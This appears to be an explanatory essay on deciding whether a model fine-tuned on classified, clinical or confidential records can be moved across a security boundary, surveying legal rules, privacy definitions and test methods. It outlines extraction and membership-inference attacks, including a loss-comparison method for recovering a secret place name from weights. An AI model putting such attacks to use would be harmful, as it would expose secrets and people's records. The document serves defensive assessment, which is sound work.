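# Checking what a trained model retains before moving it across a security boundary

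## Moving a fine-tuned model out of a protected environment

Defence departments, hospitals and companies sometimes train a general-purpose language model further on their own confidential records so that it handles their jargon, forms and staff questions better. They do this in a protected environment, such as a classified network or a research facility that patient records must not leave. Later, someone wants to use the improved model in a place where the records are not allowed. Whether the model can be moved there depends on how much of the records it retains and whether anyone can determine that.

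A *security boundary* separates an environment cleared to hold certain data from one that is not. Engineers train the model on the *protected side*, and its owners want to use it on the *receiving side*. The officials who control what crosses the boundary have long experience with documents and tables, but much less with model files, which contain several billion numbers. Computer scientists know these files better, but they have mostly measured what an attacker can extract from a model, which is a different task from certifying that it may leave the protected side.

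### Weights, loss and adapters

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. It does this using a long list of numbers called *weights*. To train the model, a computer runs a passage through it, calculates how probable the model made each word, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the same passage would come out a little more probable next time. After enough repetitions, the passages have affected the weights, but not in any one place that a person could point to, so a reviewer can't black out a passage in the weights as they could in a report.

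The probabilities matter for everything that follows, so they are worth writing down. The model splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of n tokens, the probability of the whole is a product:

p(text) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. For a long text the product is absurdly small, so engineers take logarithms, average them and flip the sign. The result is the *loss*:

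loss = −(1/n) × [ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

A low loss means that the model assigned the text a high probability. Suppose a report contains the sentence "The reserve fuel is at Karsholt", where Karsholt is an invented village whose name is treated as one token. A model that has not been trained on the sentence might assign "Karsholt" a probability of 1 in 10,000, which adds 9.2 to the sum. After training on the report, it might assign 1 in 5, which adds 1.6.

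A fall like that does not by itself reveal a secret. The loss also falls on reports that were not used in training, because they share the same jargon and layout. The important part of the fall is the part that only the sensitive report can explain, and isolating it takes some care.

Training a model from scratch takes enormous amounts of text and computing power, so most organisations *fine-tune* an existing model, which means they continue its training on a smaller, specialised dataset. A writer for AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence, compares the base model to a genius fresh out of college whom fine-tuning turns into a specialist. During training, engineers save copies of the model's weights, called *checkpoints*. A *clean checkpoint* is one saved before the model was trained on any sensitive data.

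Fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Freezing those weights and training a small set of extra ones, called an *adapter*, takes fewer computing resources. In a common design, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a table of weights W stays frozen while training fits two thin tables, B and A, and the model then uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. Thin tables of width 16 together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many.

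Engineers can store an adapter in its own file. Deleting that file leaves the unchanged base model, but it also removes any improvement from fine-tuning, so deletion is rarely a satisfactory solution. Engineers can instead merge the adapter by adding BA to W and ship a single file. Merging hides little from a recipient who also has the base model, because subtracting W from the merged weights recovers BA, apart from rounding error.

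### Three kinds of transfer

Military transfers run from a more secret network to a less secret one. The US Department of Defense grades its cloud environments by "Impact Level". According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), IL5 is the highest grade for controlled unclassified information, IL6 is for classified data, and IL7 is for top secret and other highly sensitive material. Suppose an office working at IL6 fine-tunes a model on its reports and finds that it drafts well, and colleagues in unclassified logistics want to use it too. Their platform, GenAI.mil, is at IL5. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes how the platform's version of ChatGPT is used for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A model fine-tuned on old reports would be good at this work.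 But over 1.3 million people had used the platform by May 2026, so any secret transferred with the model would be exposed to a very large audience.

In medicine, the protected side is often a *trusted research environment*, a controlled facility where approved researchers analyse patient records and staff check everything that goes out. In a table, staff look for cells that count so few patients that a reader could identify one. If a team fine-tunes a model on clinical notes and asks to share it with other hospitals or the public, staff can't use this check because the model file has no patient counts. Sharing the model can also harm patients without leaking a note. If the notes all came from an HIV clinic, showing that a particular person's record was among them is already a disclosure.

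Commercial transfers go from one client's private deployment to a vendor's general product. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) lists material that a client might hand over for training: a law firm's case documents, a drug company's internal research, an investment bank's risk models. A model fine-tuned on such files could be very useful to the client and to a competitor who obtained it. If the vendor adds the improvement to its general product, the competitor can get it by subscribing.

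### The Pentagon plan of March 2026

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, commercial models on classified networks had used secret documents only to answer questions and had not been trained on them, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Under the plan, a copy of a company's model would be trained in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Trials on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite imagery, would come first.

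Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* describes a concern raised by Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI. If the whole department uses the same model, people could get information out of it that they aren't cleared to see. Public exposure is not the main concern in his argument, because the trained models would stay in military hands.

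Mehta's point depends on the difference between giving a model documents to read and training it on them. When a model only reads, software fetches documents from a library, passes them to the model along with the question, and often wipes the session afterwards. The library can restrict which documents each user can reach, so an analyst working on Iraq gets the Iraq documents, and a question about China turns up nothing. Training the model on the documents removes these restrictions, because everyone who queries the model queries the same weights. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a company that prepares documents for such libraries, told German that "compartmentalization goes out the window". Raymond sells the alternative, which is a reason for some caution, but the description of the mechanism is accurate. A security boundary can therefore lie between users of the same network,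 and a model can cross it without anyone moving a file.

The plan's progress since then is hard to establish. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight firms, among them OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA and SpaceX, to deploy their technology at IL6 and IL7. At the end of August ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the unclassified platform. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that about 90% of the classified work on Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers. The department and the company had fallen out over contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. These developments concern where models run and don't show whether anyone has begun training them on classified data.

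Outsiders have little other information. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that the department had released no meaningful information about the guardrails in its AI contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. AFCEA describes fine-tuning as already under way behind "air-gapped walls", meaning on networks with no connection to the outside. This need not contradict the March report, since a government laboratory can fine-tune an openly published model without a vendor's help.

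The break with Anthropic also suggests how a transfer question could arise without anyone planning a transfer. If the department had already trained Claude on classified data, the split would have left behind weights that Anthropic built and that training on government secrets had changed. The accounts of the March plan establish who owns the data, but not who owns the weights.

### An invented example

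Real cases are almost always secret, so this example is invented. A defence agency takes an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its parameters (also called weights). Its engineers use a classified network to train a LoRA adapter on 75,000 internal reports. The agency now wants to put the fine-tuned model on an unclassified network that contractors use.

The agency knows of two especially important secrets in the reports. The location of a reserve fuel depot appears in a single report. A fault that makes a radar unreliable in heavy rain appears in fifty, sometimes in the same words and sometimes paraphrased. The reports also contain many other sensitive details that nobody has listed.

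The set-up is realistic enough. According to TechSpot, two of the suppliers in the May agreements, Nvidia and Reflection AI, brought a push towards open models, which a defence user can inspect and modify. The file sizes are realistic too. At two bytes per weight, the base model fills about 16 gigabytes. An adapter with thin tables of width 16 throughout would have around 42 million weights and fill about 84 megabytes, so everything the model learned from 75,000 reports would fit on an ordinary memory stick.

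### Query access and weight access

The agency could let the contractors use the model without giving it to them. With *query access*, the model stays on the agency's machines, and contractors can only send inputs and read outputs. The agency can log every query, limit how many they send, filter the answers and withhold the underlying probabilities. If something leaks, the agency can switch the service off.

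Query access is still not safe, because a patient contractor may need to recover only one confidential passage. Published attacks recover some passages and miss many others, so German goes too far in warning that the right prompting could reveal the contents of any confidential file used in training.

*Weight access* means holding a copy of the weights, and it removes all of those controls. The holder can run millions of prompts with nobody watching, strip out the filters, train the model further, and compute the exact loss of any sentence. To find the depot, the holder could fill the gap in "The reserve fuel is at ___" with each of ten thousand place names and look for the name whose loss fell furthest below its loss under the public base model. This would take a few minutes of computing. It might well fail for a secret that appeared in only one report, but the holder loses nothing by failing,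 and there will be a better method to try next year.

This last point is why handing over weights cannot be undone. Weights are easy to copy, and copying leaves the original intact. The agency can ask for the file's return or demand its deletion, but it cannot verify that no other copy exists. The depot may stay secret for decades, and the decision to release has to hold up that long against attacks that nobody has yet invented. Reporting rules help only a little. Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, contractors that supply frontier models would have 72 hours after discovering a theft of weights to report it. An early warning lets the agency move the fuel, but it does not bring the weights back.

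### The trouble with "nothing is left"

Before it releases the model, the agency would like somebody to sign a statement that the model retains nothing from the secret reports. One answer that names the depot would disprove the statement, but testers have no similar way to prove it, because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a typical size, there are more than 10¹⁰² possible prompts of twenty tokens. If testers send a million of them and see no secret, they have learned only how the model responds to those million. They have also searched only for secrets they knew to look for, which in the example means two, plus any others that somebody listed.

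There is a deeper difficulty. Read literally, "nothing is left" is false of any fine-tuned model worth moving. If the reports had left no trace in the weights, the agency would be holding the base model, which it could download on the unclassified side for free. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described the bind to German as a Catch-22: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." The claim therefore has to shrink to something like "nothing that matters, to anyone who might plausibly look", and then people can disagree about what matters and who might look. (Some rules on classified material may not allow even that much room, if a model takes on the status of its training data whatever it can be made to reveal. Specialists also disagree about what counts as memorising a text in the first place.)

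People who argue that a model is fit to cross offer four kinds of evidence:

- Attacks on the model failed. Testers tried to make it reproduce its training text (an *extraction attack*), or tried to work out from its behaviour whether a given report was in the training set (*membership inference*), and got little or nothing.
- The training itself had a limit built in. *Differential privacy* caps, mathematically, how much any one record can change the resulting model. The cap covers the depot, with its single report, much better than the radar fault, with its fifty.
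- Engineers took the data out again. *Unlearning* methods change a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen reports had never been in the set, and further tests then check whether the change worked.
- The model never had the data. Engineers go back to a clean checkpoint, retrain from there on permitted material only, and document the chain of checkpoints, data and code, the model's *lineage*. Here the evidence is about where the weights came from, so it stands or falls with the records that the engineers kept.

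## Whether a model inherits the status of its training data

All four kinds of evidence are useful only if evidence can change a model's status, and no published US rule settles whether it can for every model. One view is that a model trained on secret reports is itself secret, as a photocopy of the reports would be, whatever the tests show. If so, the agency with the fuel depot may as well cancel its tests and leave the model on the classified network. The other view is that status depends on content, so a model is secret if and only if somebody could get a secret out of it. The existing rules fit this second view better than the comparison with a photocopy suggests.

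### The argument for inheritance

The argument has three premises:

1. Classification attaches to information in any form, and weights are a form.
2. Weights trained on classified text may contain its information, or reveal it to someone who asks in the right way.
3. If nobody can show that they don't, the model takes the level of its sources.

Anyone who accepts all three has to keep the model on the protected side, because testing cannot rule out that it would reveal some of its training data.

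The main US rules are in Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in December 2009 and reproduced on the White House's *21st Century Government* page. The order counts as "information" any knowledge that people can communicate and any documentary material, "regardless of its physical form or characteristics", that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A file of weights on a government disk easily meets this description, even if a company built the model and still owns it, because government control is enough.

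This settles less than it seems to. The order classifies information, and a disk or a sheet of paper is classified only because of the information on it. Agencies rely on the distinction whenever they send secrets over public lines. Once approved equipment has encrypted a message, they handle the scrambled version as unclassified, although every word of the original is there for anyone with the key. What a recipient can recover therefore already counts for something. (The comparison won't get a model released. Cryptographers have spent decades working out how hard particular ciphers are to break, and nobody has anything similar for a set of weights.)

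### Training as derivative classification

Most new documents become classified through *derivative classification*. Under the order, someone does this by copying or rewording classified information in a new document, or by "generating in new form" the same information. The new document must then carry markings that match its source. An analyst who summarises a secret report copies the report's markings onto the summary. If there are several sources, the analyst lists them and keeps the summary classified for the longest period that applies to any of them.

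"Generating in new form" refers to the classified information itself, though the phrase sounds a lot like training. Agencies mark reports portion by portion, so an analyst can copy the unclassified paragraphs of a secret report into an unclassified memo. Similarly, someone who had read all 75,000 reports could write a guide to the agency's abbreviations and page layouts, and the guide would be unclassified unless one of the abbreviations revealed classified information. A document derived from a classified source is therefore classified only if it conveys some of the classified information.

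A reviewer can check a memo by reading it against its sources, but nobody can read an adapter, and an adapter can retain information to varying degrees. In the earlier example, training raised the probability of "Karsholt" from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5. About one answer in five would name the right village, so it would be hard to deny that the model restates the report. Suppose instead that the probability had risen only to 1 in 2,000. A contractor who asked would almost always see some other village, but someone with both the tuned and the base weights could compare them and might notice that Karsholt's probability had grown fivefold while those of the other names had barely moved. The order's drafters were thinking of sentences, which either give the location or don't, and their definition doesn't decide this case.

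A paraphrase of a classified finding is also classified. If the model's output includes a warning to a contractor that the radar is unreliable in heavy rain, it restates a classified finding, possibly in words that appear in none of the fifty reports. A test that looks only for copied passages would miss it.

Full inheritance would also lead to odd marking requirements. The implementing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Classified National Security Information* (2010), allow information that would clearly reveal a human intelligence source to stay classified for up to 75 years. If one of the 75,000 reports contained such information, the model could carry the 75-year marking and a list of all 75,000 reports as sources, even though it would be obsolete within about two years.

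Under the order, when classified information makes up a small part of an otherwise unclassified document, the person marking it should, where practicable, put that part in a classified addendum. An adapter in its own file resembles an addendum, so the base weights could remain unclassified while the adapter stays on the classified network. However, this would defeat the purpose of moving the model, because the adapter is the part people want to move.

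### Secrets that no single document contains

Leaving the secret reports out of the training set does not entirely avoid the problem. Under the order, officials may classify a *compilation* of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an association that meets the standards for classification and that no single item reveals. Suppose the agency trains a model only on unclassified paperwork, such as tanker bookings, road closures and overtime claims, and no document mentions a depot. The model might still answer "Karsholt" when a contractor asks where a large fuel delivery in the region would probably go.

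However, the order defines a compilation as an aggregation of *unclassified* items, so the rule doesn't cover 75,000 secret reports that might be more sensitive together than any one of them is alone. The rule also depends on somebody finding the association. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a reviewer can act alone if existing guidance covers the matter, for instance because a guide lists depot locations as secret. If the compilation reveals something new that may need protection, the reviewer has to refer it to an official with the authority to classify information for the first time. Finding an association is harder in a model than in a folder of documents, because a diligent reviewer can read and think about every document but has to think of the right question to ask the model.

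### Who has to prove it

The premise about missing proof puts the burden on whoever wants to move the model. The order has two provisions that resolve doubt the other way, but they were written for a different kind of doubt. Under them, officials should not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to, and should choose the lower level if the doubt is about the level. Both are in the part of the order on *original* classification, where an official decides for the first time whether a fact needs protecting. Here, the depot's location is already known to need protecting, and the doubt is about whether it is in the weights.

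The procedure for people who lack classifying authority is a closer parallel. If they produce information they believe should be classified, they must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. It is therefore normal to treat an uncertain item as secret while someone decides, but this procedure doesn't support doing so indefinitely when the people responsible have no way to decide.

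Officials' incentives probably matter more than the order's wording. On paper, they risk sanctions both for negligently disclosing secrets and for negligently classifying things that shouldn't be classified. In practice, leaking details of a depot could end a career, while it's hard to imagine anyone losing a job for keeping a useful model on the wrong network. The premise that a model inherits the status of its training data is therefore a weak reading of the order, though it is probably an accurate prediction of what a cautious officer will do.

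### The intelligence agencies' test

One US directive does address models directly. It is *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 505, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Avril Haines signed it on 17 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. ODNI later made technical amendments and includes the directive in its public list.

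Under the directive, each agency's chief AI officer must determine whether a model has the "reasonable potential to reveal or recreate" the classified data it has been exposed to. If it does, its outputs carry the highest classification and strictest controls that apply to any of that data, unless established guidance supports a different marking for a particular output. If it does not, staff classify its outputs as they would comparable work done without AI. The model must run on a system approved for the data it processes, the data it could reasonably reveal, and "the capabilities that the AI itself reveals".

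This is a test of content, so a model trained on secret reports may sit on an unclassified machine, as far as those reports are concerned, if it has no reasonable potential to reveal them. The wording also doesn't make "secret" the default when the officer is unsure. A model that fails the test is treated almost as if it had fully inherited the status of its training data. One top secret report among the 75,000 would make every output top secret by default, even a reworded routine notice.

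The phrase about capabilities also covers models that do not reproduce any training data. For example, if a militia learned that a model was unusually good at spotting the coded phrases in its messages, it would know from that alone that somebody was reading them. No extraction test would detect this problem, because the secret is the model's ability itself.

ODNI's directive doesn't define "reasonable potential". It leaves the intelligence community's chief AI officer to develop guidelines and to resolve cases where agencies reach conflicting answers. It also doesn't distinguish between people who can only send prompts to a model and people who hold the model file, though the same model could easily pass for the first group and fail for the second. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* reported in March 2026 that the office was developing a policy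 framework and standards to speed up adoption, which would be a sensible place to clarify both points.

The directive covers only the intelligence community, so it does not apply to a defence logistics agency with no intelligence role. The invented agency could adopt the same test voluntarily, but it could not cite the directive as its authority for releasing the model.

### Guidance that stops short of the weights

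Rules that apply more widely cover models in less detail. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) supervises classification across the US government. In Notice 2026-01, dated 30 March, ISOO (2026) prohibited agency staff from putting classified information into any AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to an environment not accredited for such information. ISOO described "open" systems that may update their "internal parameters" as they take in data, but it gave no rule for the status of parameters that classified data has changed.

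Copying the agency's tuned model to the unclassified network puts classified information on an unaccredited system if and only if the weights are classified information. Someone who consults the notice to find out whether the weights are classified therefore needs to know the answer already.

In version 2 of its cybersecurity guide for AI systems, published in July 2025, the Defense Department chose not to discuss differences of classification, beyond a reminder that missions involving Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of closely held intelligence, must follow existing policies (DoD, 2025). Because AI systems take in and aggregate so much data, staff who dispose of one must account for its weights as well as the data, test results and software containers, so that sensitive material doesn't leave the department's control.

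The disposal passage supports only the premise that weights may contain their training data. Officials lose little if they wipe an unwanted model unnecessarily, but refusing to move a model that people want deprives them of its use. The same guide also recommends storing models in a secure catalogue where other missions can find them and fine-tune them for new tasks, which would make little sense if every past use tied a model permanently to one network. Its most relevant advice on status is to examine a system's outputs at least every time officials re-authorise it and consider whether they call for a different impact level, which also bases the decision on content.

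### Holding a model and holding its data

Intelligence agencies face a similar question about privacy. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, and guidelines approved by the Attorney General restrict what they may collect and keep about Americans. If an agency licenses a commercial model trained on a large part of the internet, has it collected the personal details of everyone who appears in that data?

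Government lawyers said in interim guidance in 2024 that acquiring a model generally does not amount to collecting its training data. Exceptions depend on the facts, particularly whether the agency could recover the data in its original form, perhaps by reverse-engineering the model, and whether it was authorised to do so and intended to. The text is available in AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024), an unofficial copy in a public archive of AI policy documents. AGORA labels the guidance as proposed, but the intelligence community's own *AI Ethics* page lists it alongside other guidance.

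The lawyers took a stricter line on fine-tuning. An agency that trains a model on information it has collected must follow its guidelines for that information, including any applicable rules on using, searching, keeping and sharing it. Rules written for searches of the data may also apply to prompts. The guidance neither addresses nor authorises sharing a tuned model with another agency or an outsider, so anyone who wants to do that must seek separate consideration.

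In *The Collection Fallacy* (2026), an article in a national security law journal, Feldman reads the guidance as a rule of inheritance, under which a tuned model acquires the compliance status of its data as if it were a database. Feldman then describes what would follow from that rule. Under the Defense Department's version of the guidelines, staff may keep unevaluated information about Americans for no more than five years. An administrator can delete an expired record from a database, but nobody can reliably remove one document's influence from a set of weights, so a single expired document might force the agency to discard the model. Before sharing a large volume of such information, senior officials must certify that a smaller amount would not be enough, but there is no way to share less of a model. Everyone who used the model might also need permission to see the entire training set.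 The rule that searches must be narrow and justified in writing would be hard to apply to a model, because it presupposes records to search.

Feldman expects agencies to avoid all this by buying opaque commercial models, or by attaching a document library to a model they haven't tuned. Some tuned models are already in use, though, including Scale AI's Defense Llama, which the company trained on military doctrine, humanitarian law and intelligence-community guides. Feldman argues that compliance "should attach to what the user sees", and proposes a safe harbour for any model whose builders can show that it doesn't memorise, have tested it with hostile prompts, and filter personal details from its answers.

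That standard is workable for a model that stays on the agency's machines, but not for a file that crosses the boundary, because the recipient can remove the filter and see what it was hiding. Feldman also relies heavily on the claim that a model holds no copy of its training documents, while acknowledging research in which models reproduced passages from them. The argument about the rules is much better than the argument about the technology. Deletion dates and search logs make little sense for weights, and the agencies need rules designed for them. But the existing rules' poor fit doesn't show whether a particular model would reveal a particular record. The promised six-monthly reviews of the guidance had produced no public revision by the time Feldman wrote.

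### The European test for personal data

European privacy regulators have come closer to a general rule for weights. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models store no personal data, so merely holding one raises no privacy issue. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different position that December in Opinion 28/2024, which Ireland's regulator had requested. Under the opinion, regulators must judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

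The Board thus puts the burden of proof on the party that says the model is clean, roughly as the inheritance argument does, but it lets that party meet the burden with evidence. If a developer trains a model unlawfully and then demonstrably makes it anonymous before anyone deploys it, the Board's view is that the original breach should not affect the model's later use. A rule based on descent would not allow this, because the model's origin would still be unlawful.

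How much evidence is enough depends on the setting, since a model on a hospital's internal network faces fewer attackers than one on a public website. The opinion includes membership inference among the attacks to consider. The HIV clinic's model from the earlier example could therefore never repeat a line of any note and still not be anonymous, if an outsider could establish that a named patient's record was in the training set.

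Later decisions have followed this approach. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on coded comments that a bank-resolution authority had passed to a consultancy. It held that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on who can work out whose data it is. In July 2025, France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, published guidance that developers should test whether personal data can be extracted from their models and document the results. The CNIL also accepts that privacy law may not apply to the use of a system with adequate safeguards, even if the bare model isn't anonymous. A hospital with good grounds to treat a guarded service as anonymous may therefore have no such grounds for the same weights once it copies them to a memory stick.

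The test would apply to classified material, with a large adjustment for the attacker's resources. A hospital has to consider the means available to an insurer, a journalist or a curious researcher. The agency with the depot has to assume that its attacker is a foreign intelligence service with specialists, money and decades to work, which is reasonably likely to use many more means.

### Song lyrics and photographs

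Copyright courts have had to decide whether a model's weights contain a particular work, a question even closer to the second premise. Two rulings issued a week apart in November 2025 differed.

On 4 November the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. By then Getty had dropped its claims about the generated images and about the training, which it could not show had happened in Britain. One remaining claim was that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected this claim, finding that the weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs and never had.

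On 11 November a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case GEMA, the German music rights society, had brought over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics largely intact. The court concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights, and that fixing them there was an act of copying separate from the model's answers.

The Munich court went further in July 2026, when GEMA won against the music generator Suno. The songs at issue included "Atemlos", "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young", according to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards part of the original but is still a copy of it. It also reports that they found four infringements for six sample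 compositions: in the training, in the memorisation within the model, in the outputs, and in offering the model to the public. The last finding is the important one for a security boundary because, on this reasoning, someone who makes a model available also makes available the works that can be extracted from it.

The courts in the Suno and London cases disagree about what weights are, but much of the difference between their rulings lies in what the claimants tried to prove. The Freelance presents the Suno ruling as a direct contradiction of the London one. GEMA showed the judges particular songs that the model had output. Getty, by the end, was not relying on the model outputting any photograph. It argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying, whether or not any copy remained inside. The London court rejected this inheritance argument.

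These are all first-instance rulings, and in December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the point about weights. Even if the Munich approach prevails everywhere, it will help the agency only a little, because a copyright owner can pick a few songs and show that the model reproduces them, while the agency needs to know about every secret in 75,000 reports, and nobody has listed most of those secrets. Famous lyrics are also an easy case because many websites repeat them. They are more like the radar fault than the depot, which appears in a single report.

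### Clients and vendors

A contract can make a model inherit the status of its training data. A law firm can require a vendor to treat anything derived from the firm's files, including a tuned model, as the firm's confidential information. The vendor then can't use the model for anyone else, even if no one could extract a sentence from it. Some confidentiality agreements instead give the recipient more freedom through a "residuals" clause, which lets its staff use whatever they happen to remember. Lawyers wrote these clauses with human memory in mind, so a vendor who claims that an adapter counts as such memory should expect a dispute.

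Trade-secret law can reach a model whatever the contract provides. Under an EU directive from 2016, courts can act against goods whose design or functioning significantly benefits from a trade secret that someone unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed. The secret need not be recoverable from the goods. A model tuned on a drug company's failed experiments could fall under this rule simply because it had become better at chemistry, provided that the vendor had gone beyond what the company allowed. (US regulators have reached similar results by ordering companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data.)

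The client also has obligations, because in the EU and the United States information remains a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A client who approves a general release of the tuned model without checking what it outputs may lose trade secret protection and the right to sue anyone who uses the information.

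## What it means for a model to retain something

ODNI's directive and the European opinion both tie a model's status to what somebody could get out of it. An owner who wants to move a model therefore has to argue that it retains nothing, or nothing that matters. *Retained information* means anything about the sensitive data that a person can learn from the model and could not learn without it. "It retains nothing" can stand for at least five claims, listed here from strongest to weakest:

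1. *Noninterference*: the weights would have been the same whatever the sensitive data had been.
2. *Bounded influence*: adding or removing any one record could have changed the resulting model only slightly.
3. *Undetectable use*: no test can tell whether a given record was in the training data.
4. *Resistance to named attacks*: the attacks on a stated list do not recover the content.
5. *Clean ordinary use*: the content does not appear when people use the model for its normal work.

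Noninterference and bounded influence depend on what the model would have been if the data had been different, so nobody can establish them by examining the finished model alone. Undetectable use covers every possible test, including those nobody has invented. Testers can directly check only the two weakest claims.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced noninterference for computers that people with different clearances share. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, describes it as an experiment. Take the full sequence of commands that everyone has given the machine, and call it α. Delete ("purge") the commands of all users who must not influence Bob, and run what is left from the same starting state. The machine is secure if Bob cannot tell the two runs apart, whatever command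 a he tries next:

output(α, a) = output(purge(α), a)

This has to hold for every α and every a, so one sequence that lets Bob see a difference is enough to break it.

*Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) adapted the definition to trained models. If two training sets differ only in documents that a group of users may not read, the models trained on them must give those users the same probabilities for every output. The contractors in the fuel depot example may read none of the 75,000 reports, so replacing all of them with cookery recipes should change nothing the contractors see. An attacker with the contractors' access could then run any test and learn nothing about the reports. No fine-tuned model worth moving can meet this standard, which takes "nothing is left" literally.

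Noninterference is more useful to engineers when users have different permissions. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (*Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, 2023) trained a separate module on each body of restricted data and switched on only the modules each user was allowed to benefit from. This would address Mehta's worry about a single model serving a whole department, but it doesn't help a contractor who is cleared for none of the data.

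Moving the fuel depot model is therefore an exception to noninterference. Wutschitz and colleagues use the term "declassification" for opening a model tuned on a whole sensitive dataset to users who can't read all of it. Rushby allows for such exceptions with a trusted "downgrader", the only route information may take from a higher level to a lower one. Noninterference can guarantee that nothing bypasses the downgrader, but it provides no rule for what the downgrader should let through. The four weaker claims are candidates for that rule.

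### Which claims imply which

Noninterference implies the other four claims, except for content that the model could have got elsewhere. It is bounded influence with the bound set to zero. According to Wutschitz and colleagues, if users can read whatever they contributed, noninterference is equivalent to differential privacy with both parameters set to zero.

Limiting how much one report can influence a model makes the report's use undetectable only if the limit is tight. If adding or removing the report can change the probability of any resulting model by a factor of at most 1.1, a tester who starts from even odds can guess whether the agency used it with at most 52% accuracy. If the factor is 20, the tester could be right 95% of the time.

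If no test can detect whether a model was trained on a record, no attack can extract that record, because a successful extraction would itself be such a test. If an attack recovers the depot's location only from models trained on its report, a tester can run the attack and see whether the location comes out. *SoK* (2022), a survey that restates privacy attacks as games between a trainer and an attacker, proves several such links, but it also proves that a model can resist membership inference and still allow an attacker to reconstruct a record. The membership game scores the attacker on randomly drawn records, while the reconstruction game gives the attacker every training record except the target. A good average result on membership inference therefore doesn't show that an unusual record, such as the depot's report, is protected.

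A model that resists every attack on a list can still reveal retained information in ordinary use if the list doesn't include what ordinary users do. For example, testers might give the model the first half of each report and check whether it produces the second half. They would miss that it mentions the radar fault whenever a contractor asks for a maintenance schedule.

A membership test can identify a model's training texts even when an extraction attack recovers none of them. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained some models for which a membership test scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while an extraction attack recovered nothing. An agency that ran only the extraction attack on such a model would not have learned that its training texts could be identified almost perfectly.

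### A fact in fifty reports

The implications have a worse gap, because bounded influence and undetectable use concern individual records, and a secret may be spread over many. The radar fault appears in fifty reports. If the agency had left out any one of them, the model would still have learned the fault from the other forty-nine. Each report could therefore have little influence and go undetected by every membership test, while anyone who queried the model could still learn that the radar is unreliable in heavy rain.

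Bounding the influence of each report gives some protection to groups of reports, but that protection weakens quickly as the group grows. If one report can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of 1.1, fifty together can change it by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. The agency could instead treat all fifty reports as a single record and bound that record's influence, but it would have to find all fifty, including those that describe the fault in different words, and do the same for every other secret that nobody has listed.

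Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, use an invented conversation to show how hard it is to remove a secret from text. Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Deleting Alice's messages leaves Bob's message telling Charlie the news, as well as Bob's question about custody of the children, which never mentions a divorce. Information can also stay secret when many people discuss it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, for about a year before they published. Brown and colleagues conclude that no number of people is large enough for shared information to safely count as public. Removing duplicate texts wouldn't have protected the journalists, because their emails discussed the same subject without copying one another.

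*Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) uses a different unit, the secret passage. A passage is confidential if an attacker who sees the model cannot tell whether engineers trained it on the passage or on a blank in its place. This definition suits the depot case, where one sentence gives the location. Somebody still has to mark the passage, and according to the paper, one secret may reveal another.

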